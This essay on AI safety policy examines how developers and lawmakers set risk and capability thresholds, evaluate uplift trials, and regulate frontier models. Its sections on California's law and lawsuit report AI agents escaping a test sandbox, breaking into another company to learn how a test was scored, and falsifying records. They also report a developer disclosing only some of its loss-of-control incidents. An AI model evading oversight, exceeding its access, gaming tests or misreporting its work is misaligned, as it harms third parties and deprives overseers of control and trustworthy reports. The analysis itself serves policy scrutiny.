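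Some thresholds that look like measurements are judgements too. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested it on 33 questions about biological weapons and set the level of concern at outperforming experts on more than 80% of them. It is hard to see why the figure should be 80% rather than 60%. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 questions, short of the 27 needed to reach that level, though Anthropic thought the human grading was unreliable. For a set of virology questions with pictures, the level of concern was the experts' average score of 22.1%. An earlier model had already passed that level, and Anthropic had not given it stronger safeguards.

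Anthropic has acknowledged being "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold", according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology.

### Estimated probability and harm

Even a sound judgement that a disaster is possible leaves open how likely it is. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, noticed that companies mostly considered only the possibility. They proposed that developers begin with the amount of risk they would accept. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, for instance a rule that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack by more than a stated amount. A developer would derive a capability threshold from it in three steps:

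1. Set the risk threshold.
2. Build a risk model, which traces the routes from a model's abilities to the harm.
3. Find the ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.

Other industries have such limits. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. These figures serve the same purpose as the return period of a flood. Copying them would do little to settle where the bound should lie, though, because industries and countries set different limits. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year.

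Here is how the derivation might go, with every number invented. Suppose people make 100 attempts a year at a biological attack, each has a 0.01% chance of success, and a success kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is

100 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 a year

If a model raises the chance of success to 0.1%, expected deaths rise to 100,000 a year. Suppose the developer accepts at most 1,000 additional expected deaths a year. The chance of success may then rise by only 1,000 ÷ (100 × 1,000,000), or 0.001 percentage points, from 0.01% to 0.011%. The capability threshold therefore belongs where a model makes attackers 1.1 times as likely to succeed.

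A tenfold error in one input changes these results a great deal:

| Input changed | Expected deaths a year without the model | With the model | Uplift at which the threshold belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1.1 times |
| 10 attempts a year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2 times |
| 1,000 attempts a year | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.01 times |
| 1% chance of success with the model | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.1 times |
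| 0.01% chance of success with the model | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.1 times |

In the last row the model does no harm. Nobody knows the number of serious attempts to within a factor of ten, and the chance of success with a new model is probably harder to estimate.

A rough estimate can be good enough if the risk is far from the limit. In a sample safety case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in ten million a year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The hypothetical model in their example adds about 8.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful attack, which is more than 800,000 times the limit. The decision would be the same even if that estimate were 100 times too high. It is harder to show that a model is under the limit. With 100 attempts a year, such a model could add no more than about one in a billion to each attempt's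 chance of success, and no experiment with human participants could detect so small a change.

Koessler and colleagues still see several advantages in risk thresholds. A developer that measured every danger in the same unit could notice that it was spending heavily on a small risk and neglecting a larger one. A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for the developer to decide, once a model is finished, that whatever risk it poses is acceptable. The developer could get under the limit by lowering its risk estimate, so Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate experts about separate stages of an attack, which makes it harder for any one person to steer the overall estimate.

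They conclude that companies should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, at least until risk estimates improve. They add that regulators, rather than companies, have the most legitimate claim to decide how much risk is acceptable. This seems right, and publishing even a poor estimate would help. If a developer wrote that it had assumed 100 attempts a year, an intelligence agency with better information could correct that number, whereas a phrase like "significant uplift" is too vague to correct.

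### A network of probabilities

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose making and updating such estimates with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables. Each variable, or node, has several possible states and a probability for each. An arrow from "message quality" to "victim clicks" means that the quality of a message affects the chance that the victim clicks on it.

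Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. They cite an experiment in which largely automated, personalised messages got 54% of recipients to click, about as many as messages by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 60% of phishing messages are now of the better kind. The overall share of recipients who click is then

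0.6 × 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.12 ≈ 37%

If a new model raises the share of better messages to 90%, the chance of a click is about 50%. The network can also be used to reason backwards from a click. If 60% of messages are of the better kind, the chance that a clicked message was one of them is 0.324 ÷ 0.372, or about 87%. A useful network would have many more nodes, including the price of criminal tools, the strength of spam filters and the number of people attempting fraud.

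Filling in those nodes takes several kinds of data. Tests of the model can show how well it writes, how easily people get around its refusals, and whether it can plan and run a campaign by itself. Security companies can report what criminals do and what their tools cost. The network also requires past phishing volumes and studies of how many people AI would raise to a higher skill level. Where data is missing, experts give a probability and their confidence in it. A confident opinion then counts as, say, fifty observations and a hesitant one as five, so real evidence gradually outweighs both.

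Some of the data exists, such as an industry group's count of about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, roughly four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020. But that count does not show how much of the increase AI caused, which is the figure the network requires. Jackson and colleagues also warn that companies selling protection may exaggerate the threat, and that there is no set of past AI disasters to check a network against. They do not offer a definitive threshold, and they accept that how much risk is intolerable is a question for society rather than statistics.

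Phishing is probably the best case for the method, because it happens every day and a wrong prediction soon becomes obvious. A network for biological weapons would consist mostly of expert opinion, though the experts would at least have to write down their assumptions.

### Experiments on uplift

A developer can measure how much a model helps people, rather than estimate it, by giving the model to one group but not another and comparing their work. If the group with the model does much better at the steps that normally stop attackers, the developer concludes that the model has reached the threshold.

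Anthropic ran a human uplift trial before it adopted its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, and the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the design. Three more trials appeared in 2026: the laboratory study by Hong and colleagues; a study of computer-based problems by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*; and a study led by Amazon researchers, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. In all four trials, the comparison group had the internet but no AI model.

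| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Groups of 8 to 10 | Plan how to acquire a biological weapon, in up to two days | Uplift of 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 beginners | Eight weeks of practical laboratory work | 5.2% finished the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices | Eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
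| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Plan an attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Material uplift for radiological weapons only |

Anthropic chose the internet as the comparison because it is the most easily accessible alternative to a model. The participants used a version of Claude without its safeguards, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded their plans against a detailed rubric. The ratios in the table come from Gupta and colleagues, who compare earlier trials with their own. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, called the performance with Opus 4 "significantly greater" than with Google search or earlier models, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

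The ratio is rough because each group had so few people. If one participant out of nine scored 90% instead of 20%, the group's average would rise by about eight points. The participants also only made plans and did not carry them out. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* reports Anthropic's finding that both Claude 4 models made mistakes serious enough to stop many attackers from succeeding in practice.

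So the trial did not show that Opus 4 was over the threshold. Anthropic claimed only that clearly ruling out the risk was "not possible" (quoted in Ho and Berg's 2025 article for Epoch AI), and the trial supports that claim quite well.

Hong and colleagues came closest to the physical work. Their participants, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. Their only instruction was safety training and a short course on using AI. They had to work out which materials they needed for a series of tasks that together resemble making a virus. The models had no safety classifiers. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

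Only four of 77 people with models and five of 76 without them finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models make success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A developer whose threshold was a twofold increase could not tell from these results whether models had crossed it.

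The participants may also have used the models less effectively than they could have. Two-fifths of those with models never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in tasks done at a computer, where models working alone often did better than the novices they were assisting. If attackers learn to use models well, or let the models do the work, the uplift could be larger than these trials suggest.

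*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, warns against comparing such results directly because finding information, planning, troubleshooting and physical work are different skills. It recommends that future trials measure each one separately. This matters for thresholds because a developer can largely determine the result by choosing the task. Models appear very helpful to novices in tests on a screen, but so far much less helpful in laboratory work.

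The best protection against this is to set the rule beforehand, as Gupta and colleagues did. One of their groups planned an attack without the model and revised the plan with it the next day. Another never used the model, and a third had it from the start. Experts graded the plans without knowing which was which. Uplift counted as material only if the model significantly improved both new and revised plans, by at least a tenth of the grading scale. The uplift was material for radiological weapons, while biological weapons gave the least cause for concern. Amazon then added training and filters to reduce the radiological risk, and the model passed when the researchers tested it again.

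Their rule is strict about what counts as danger, so it could miss a model that improves only one kind of plan. In the chemical plans, for example, the model helped people refine the practical side of an existing plan but not the science, and the researchers did not count this as material uplift. The choice of a tenth of the scale is also a judgement. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts had to guess how likely each was to work.

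Trials like these are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished in August 2025 and published in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. *BioTIER*, a 2026 paper on testing whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, concludes that uplift studies are too expensive, slow and ethically constrained to replace tests of the model alone. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed no comparable human trial of biological weapons planning for the six other developers it examined. It may be better to use an occasional large trial to calibrate cheaper tests, by finding out which scores on them correspond to real help for people.

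### Marginal risk

The most contested justification starts from what other companies have already released. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what other models and tools make possible, and the case for judging a model by it goes like this:

1. People who want to cause harm can already use other models and tools.
2. If a new model adds little to these, holding it back prevents little harm.
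3. Holding it back also denies everyone else its benefits.
4. A developer should therefore set its threshold by what the model adds, rather than by the total danger.

For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues broadly agree. They insist that developers should state the added risk in absolute terms, because the same percentage rise means far more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks. They also point out that the baseline is unclear. It might be a world without AI, a world with competitors' models, or one with both competitors' models and the company's own earlier models.

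Reflection AI, an American company, uses this argument in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The company released Beam in November 2026 with weights that anyone can download. To inform that decision, it ran a small trial in which novices used either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The difference was not statistically significant.

That is weak evidence that Beam adds nothing. A small trial usually finds no significant difference whether or not one exists, so a company could make this result more likely by recruiting few people. Stating in advance how large a difference would matter, then showing that the real one is smaller, would be more convincing. Makers of generic medicines do this, but it takes many participants. A trial needs roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in success from 50% to 55%.

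Small increases also add up, across companies as well as across one developer's successive models. Alaga and Chen objected in 2025, as Jackson and colleagues report, that comparing each model with earlier AI systems treats growing danger as acceptable progress. Suppose ten companies release a model one after another, and each adds 10% to the risk left by the one before. Every company can truthfully say that its own release made little difference, but together they have multiplied the risk:

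1.1^10 ≈ 2.6

If the limit were 10% above a fixed baseline, the second release would already fail.

A defender of marginal risk can answer that the second company is being asked to give up a product because of what the first one did, while attackers use the first company's model anyway. That is right for a single decision, but the companies also influence one another. Koessler and colleagues worry that if developers count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Anthropic and OpenAI both have clauses about competitors that use versions of marginal-risk reasoning.

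The argument also works only if the existing model is as easy to misuse as the new one. A model with public weights that matches a competitor's closed model may add a lot of risk, because the competitor can screen requests and close accounts. Beam's comparison with Kimi K3 is at least appropriate in this respect. A reasonable compromise would be to let developers use marginal risk to decide what one release changes, while someone else, preferably a regulator, tracks total risk against a fixed baseline.

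### What is feasible or affordable

Some bounds reflect what a company can manage. Google stops at Security Level 2+ for cyberattacks partly because stronger security would slow innovation, and the NRC limits its design basis threat to what a private guard force can reasonably face. The reasoning is that every safeguard has drawbacks and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so the bound may lie where the drawbacks of further protection begin to outweigh its benefits.

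British safety law has long used a stricter version, under which risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A company has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next step would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Suppose a regulator values preventing a death at $10 million, and a safeguard would prevent two expected deaths a year. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending up to $20 million a year on it. Under ALARP, the company might have to spend $40 million a year, because a cost of twice the benefit is arguably not grossly disproportionate.

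Critics call ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) vague. It also requires developers to estimate the benefit of a safety measure, which brings back all the difficulties of estimating probability. The company usually knows its own costs best, but it has a reason to overstate them, and it does not bear most of the harm if the estimate is wrong.

Sometimes no affordable safeguard is good enough. If a developer cannot protect a model's weights from a leading state, it can leave that state out of its assumptions or delay the model, and cost alone does not determine which it should do. Koessler and colleagues explain that many industries therefore combine ALARP with an upper limit, above which a risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Below that limit, cost can determine how much more a company must do.

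Setting the upper limit means weighing harm against benefit. Maritime regulators borrowed a ratio of harm to benefit from aviation, which has good accident statistics, and used company revenues to estimate the benefits. Using revenue would work poorly for AI because it leaves out many of the benefits of a scientific discovery. It also doesn't account for people who bear the risk without buying the product.

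### How outsiders score the reasons

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, giving firm commitments higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider". One of the four groups of criteria, risk analysis and evaluation, covers how much risk a company accepts and how it justifies its thresholds.

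| Framework | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% |
| Best mark on every criterion combined | 54% | 39% |

The bottom row shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every point. For risk analysis, that score is only 39%, so the companies cannot fix this part simply by learning from one another.

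Meta scored highest of the twelve companies for defining how much risk it would accept, with 22%, mainly because it names the outcomes it wants to prevent. OpenAI defines severe harm partly in numbers but does not say what probability of that harm it would tolerate. None of the companies combines severity with probability or documents how it arrived at its limit.

Google scored highest, at 50%, on showing that its safeguards keep the remaining risk acceptable once a model reaches a threshold. It earned this score by giving a reason for each security level. OpenAI and Meta scored 25%, and half of the companies scored 10% or less.

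These marks measure what companies write rather than what they do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well with thresholds set far too high, and that a careful company with a terse document would score badly. Their choice of criteria also affects the scores. They place Meta slightly above Google, while another assessor, AI Lab Watch, gives Google 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic, Google and Meta have since revised their frameworks, so their scores are out of date, but the main thresholds still lack probabilities.

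The Future of Life Institute described, without grading, how eight developers compared with the European Union's code of practice, which asks companies to justify their thresholds. It concluded that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had explained how they defined their thresholds, and it found no public framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

xAI was unusual in having numerical limits. Its models had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The institute observed that xAI had not tied either number to a particular threat or safeguard. A model that was dishonest in 40% of its answers on MASK would have passed.

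## What laws and regulators fix

xAI could pick its own limits because no law set any. The European Union and California now require the largest AI developers to have a safety framework, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027. In all three places the developer still chooses most of the assumed worst case. The laws differ more in who checks the framework and what happens to a company that breaks it.

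| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act, with a voluntary Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| In force | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who chooses the assumed worst case | The developer, for at least four named risks | The developer | The developer |
| What the law specifies | Which risks to analyse, and that the developer must name its attackers | The size and type of harm | The size and type of harm |
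| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office | The Attorney General, mostly after something goes wrong | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

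For a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum is $600 million.

### The European Code of Practice

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses this risk. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta declined, so it has to show in some other way that it complies.

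Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a developer writes a framework, applies it to each model and reports the results to the AI Office. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates this process for an imaginary company. The company always analyses four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It also reviews other dangers, such as threats to infrastructure or the concentration of power, and adds any that its models make serious enough. Because manipulation is one of the four required risks, OpenAI must analyse it under the Code, even though its Preparedness Framework leaves it out.

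For each risk, the company sorts models into tiers by ability, describes the safeguards each tier needs and estimates when its models will reach the next tier. It then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, allowing for a safety margin. If it is not, the company has to add safeguards and assess the risk again before going ahead.

The company writes both the tiers and the test of what is acceptable. In METR's example, a model reaches the cyber tier when it can solve half of the hacking exercises that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The weapons tier concerns help for non-experts who want to kill more than 100 people. METR points out that the Code prescribes neither tier. If a company wrote "eighty hours" instead of eight, its tier would still be measurable, and the AI Office would have no official figure to compare it with when arguing that it was too high.

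One rule does limit this freedom. Each risk needs at least one tier above what the company's models can already do. OpenAI may no longer meet this rule. The top cyber tier in the document it published for European purposes in May 2026 has the same wording as its Critical threshold, which Astra reached in September. Unless OpenAI has since added a higher tier, or has one in an unpublished version, it has no cyber tier above what Astra can already do.

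The Code comes closest to a design basis threat in its rule on security. A developer must set a "security goal" that names the attackers its protections are meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, although it can probably choose how capable an insider to plan for. An earlier draft required every developer to meet at least RAND's SL3, but the final text dropped that minimum and left the choice to the developer. The final text also exempts models that are inferior to one anybody can download, which is sensible because a thief would have no reason to steal them.

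The Commission has been able to demand information, require changes and impose fines only since August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models put on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

### Deaths, dollars and attackers

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and review it every year. If they make a material change, they must publish it with a justification within 30 days. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has an unofficial copy of the full text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

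The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes in a single incident:

- death or serious injury for more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property, not counting a fall in share prices

The model must also do one of three listed things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade its developer's or user's control; or, with no meaningful human supervision, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

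Because of the condition about supervision, two attacks that do equal harm may not both fall within the definition. If a gang gave a model a goal and left it to work alone, the attack would qualify if it did enough damage, but the same attack might not qualify if the gang guided the model step by step.

New York's definition has the same limits of 50 people and $1 billion. They are in the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026. It replaced a version she had signed in December 2025, which had a limit of 100 people. Hochul had complained that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

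Both state laws specify a harm but not an attacker. Suppose two developers each plan to prevent a theft that could lead to more than 50 deaths. One prepares for an amateur with $1,000, and the other for a hundred professionals with $10 million. Both could comply with the law, but only the second has much chance of stopping a foreign intelligence agency. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from "internal or external parties", but it doesn't specify how skilled or well funded those parties are.

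Neither definition includes a probability, so a developer has to decide for itself whether a 1% chance of 60 deaths is "material", and whether a one-in-a-million chance is. California legislative staff acknowledged in their analysis that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain their own approach.

### Who would notice a breach

SB 53 penalizes a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about following it, so the framework is no longer just a voluntary promise. But Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The state does receive confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally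 every three months, but the companies write these themselves.

California's incident rule requires a developer to report a theft of model weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The European Code, by contrast, gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights.

The Hugging Face incident tested California's rule within seven months. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI did not have to notify the state, because the attack killed or injured no one and because the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

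The second reason is debatable. The exclusion appears in a clause about models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, and it covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing for hacking, not deception, and METR later found that some agents had falsified parts of their records. OpenAI could still reply that the clause applies only where the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Either way, a company whose agents had broken into another company could reasonably conclude that it need not tell the state.

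New York may be stricter in practice because it will have a dedicated office. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that this office can write its own rules. According to a summary by BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service, large developers will have to file disclosure statements and help fund the office. A regulator with staff and rulemaking power could at least ask a company which attackers it has in mind.

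### Why companies keep two documents

Once companies could be penalized for breaking their frameworks, they had a good reason to separate legal obligations from voluntary goals. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of the framework it keeps under the European Code.

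OpenAI explains that its Preparedness Framework may go beyond the law, uses its own definition of catastrophic risk and does not depend on legal limits on computing power. The two documents differ in several ways:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | Meeting legal duties |
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in a single incident |
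| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3 |
| Manipulation | Left out | Included, but without defined tiers |
| Loss of control | AI self-improvement has thresholds; related behaviours are research topics | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
| Models covered | No legal computing threshold | Models the laws cover, if released, and in some cases those used internally |

The legal document therefore covers much smaller disasters and more kinds of danger. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, though, its second and third tiers repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. OpenAI lowered its definition of severe harm from thousands of deaths to 50 without changing the level of ability at which it considers a model dangerous. That choice may be justified, since the same ability could lead to a small attack or a large one, but OpenAI does not explain it.

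The second cyber tier concerns help to "small organizations", whereas the High threshold does not specify who receives the help. On theft, OpenAI lists protections against insiders but names no outside attacker. The fuller framework it keeps for the European Commission may name one, since the Code requires a security goal, but the public cannot check.

SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking a promise but not for making a weak one, so a cautious lawyer will prefer modest, flexible wording in the document the law enforces. A company that keeps a second, voluntary document can put its more demanding commitments there and revise them when they become inconvenient. That still seems better than having a single document if the demanding commitments would otherwise disappear, but readers need to know which document they are reading.

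Firm wording in the legal document is also risky for the company. OpenAI lists among its protections that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models can make few outside connections. It published this at about the time its staff noticed that agents had found a way onto the internet. The law excuses statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, so whether it excuses this one would depend largely on who knew what when OpenAI published the document.

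### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these allegations.

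The complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old legal doctrine covering interference with rights the whole community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any resulting profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Four hundred such penalties would equal the maximum for one violation of SB 53, so the orders probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

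OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seems to single out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company told CNBC that it had notified the affected organisations and commissioned an independent report (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

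The first part of the reply is a good argument for rules that apply to every lab, but it doesn't address foreseeability well, because OpenAI could have foreseen a problem that every lab has identified.

### Foreseeability as a test after the fact

A framework sets the worst case a developer plans for before an incident occurs. If a court later asks whether the incident was foreseeable, it makes its own judgment about what the developer should have planned for, and the two may differ. A developer could follow its framework perfectly and still lose in court because it should have expected something the framework left out. Foreseeability is therefore a useful backstop for dangers that nobody listed, and it does not require the government to predict them.

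Whether the event was foreseeable depends largely on how the court describes it. By July 2026, it was clearly foreseeable that an AI agent would escape from its sandbox, but much less foreseeable that hundreds of agents would set up a message board, divide up the work and attack another company to find out how a test was scored. In American negligence cases, courts generally ask whether a defendant could foresee the broad type of harm rather than the exact way it came about. That approach would favour California, but Bonta has not sued for negligence, and a court might decide the case on OpenAI's public statements instead.

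A company that foresees a danger does not automatically have to prevent it regardless of the burden. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested weighing the burden of a precaution against the expected harm. The same comparison justifies acting when a developer cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold. For OpenAI, the burden would have been roughly the 20% extra computing it now uses for monitoring. That seems small compared with a break-in at another company and a two-week pause in training, at least for tests in which the models' task was to hack.

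The test also gets stricter with time, because each published incident in effect raises the bound for every developer. Now that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed agents that reached real systems during tests, no large developer can plausibly call such an escape unforeseeable.

However, the best evidence that a company foresaw a danger is usually its own record of it, such as Tepco's calculation of a 15.7-metre tsunami. A company that fears lawsuits might therefore stop making such calculations, or stop writing them down. Courts can partly correct for this by considering what a careful company would have looked for as well as what this one found. They also have to guard against hindsight, because a warning that looks obvious after an attack may have been one of hundreds at the time. Lawsuits also come after the damage, which would be too late to help much in a pandemic.

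### Should a regulator choose the attacker?

A regulator could instead do for AI what the NRC does for nuclear plants, and describe one attacker that every developer's safeguards must defeat.

The best reason to make all companies design against the same attacker is that a thief can choose the target. Suppose five companies hold similar models and each has a 2% chance a year of losing its weights. The chance that at least one does is about 10%. If one company weakens its security and its own chance rises to 20%, the group's rises to 26%. This assumes thieves don't seek out the weakest company, though they presumably would. The other four gain little from their caution, because the stolen model can do about as much harm as theirs. A common attacker would also let outsiders compare companies, and would stop a developer from changing its assumed attacker a week before a release.

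Secrecy need not stop a regulator from publishing the category of attacker that companies must defend against. The NRC keeps the number of attackers secret, but RAND's categories are already public, and a state that can spend $10 million on a theft could try spending $11 million whether or not a regulation mentioned the figure. The regulator could still keep the details of each company's defences confidential.

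It is less clear that a government has the necessary expertise. Intelligence agencies know far more than an AI company about which states are trying to steal models and how. The company knows more about what its model can do, which largely determines how much attackers want it. Defining an official attacker for companies to defend against would therefore require both kinds of knowledge, and the agency responsible would need people who could tell when a company was understating the threat to save money.

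Slow rulemaking is a serious problem. The NRC published its revised rule more than five years after the September 2001 attacks, whereas AI models took only months to go from never breaking into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network to doing so every time. California's SB 53 requires a yearly review, but only of which models and companies the law covers, not of the harm or the attackers. A regulator would need the power to change the assumed attacker quickly by order, as the NRC did in 2003, and a fixed date for reconsidering it.

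Industry influence may be the hardest problem to solve. KQED reports that California's legislators softened SB 53 to overcome industry pushback. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes a similar retreat in New York after pressure from technology companies. If the government defined the attacker that companies must prepare for, the same companies would lobby over the definition. A weak definition could be worse than none, because a company that met it could tell a court that it had done what the government required. It would help to separate the people who estimate the threat from those who consider the cost, as the Government Accountability Office recommended to the NRC.

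On balance, it makes sense to have all companies assume the same attacker when guarding against the theft of weights, provided this is a minimum they may exceed. A usable scale exists, the danger spreads from one company to the rest, and governments have information that developers lack. A common assumption makes less sense for misuse, because the right one depends on what the model can do and how closely its developer watches customers. For misbehaviour by the model itself, a regulator would do better to require monitoring during tests than to describe an opponent whose aims nobody yet knows how to measure.

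A regulator that set such a minimum would also have to decide who defends against anything stronger. Nuclear plant owners can leave defense against foreign states to the armed forces. If an AI rule stopped at SL4, some public agency would need the duty, staff and access to company networks to defend against a state that made the theft a top priority.

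## How frameworks have revised their bounds

No regulator sets the worst case that AI developers assume, so each developer decides when to change its own. Developers have given several reasons for these changes. Some followed an incident or a new view of a threat. Others came after a threshold proved hard to measure, a safeguard looked infeasible for one company, or a rival's conduct changed what a developer's own caution could achieve.

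| Date | Revision | Main reason | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic stops treating autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards | Threat | Loosened |
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for AI research | Threat | Tightened |
| October 2024 | Anthropic drops its sixfold buffer | Measurement | Loosened |
| March 2025 | Anthropic splits the research threshold and adds one for states' weapons programmes | Threat | Clarified and widened |
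| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion | Poor fit with its new criteria | Loosened |
| April 2025 | OpenAI lets itself adjust safeguards after a rival's release | Rivals | Loosened, with conditions |
| May 2025 | Anthropic leaves out sophisticated insiders | Threat | Loosened |
| February 2026 | Anthropic separates its own plans from its advice to the industry | Feasibility and rivals | Loosened |
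| April 2026 | Google moves to Security Level 2+ | Threat | Tightened |
| April 2026 | Anthropic defines a doubling of AI progress | Measurement | Clarified |
| May 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its novel-weapons threshold | Threat | Mostly loosened |
| July 2026 | Anthropic excludes steady or slowing progress from its research threshold | Measurement | Clarified, and probably loosened |
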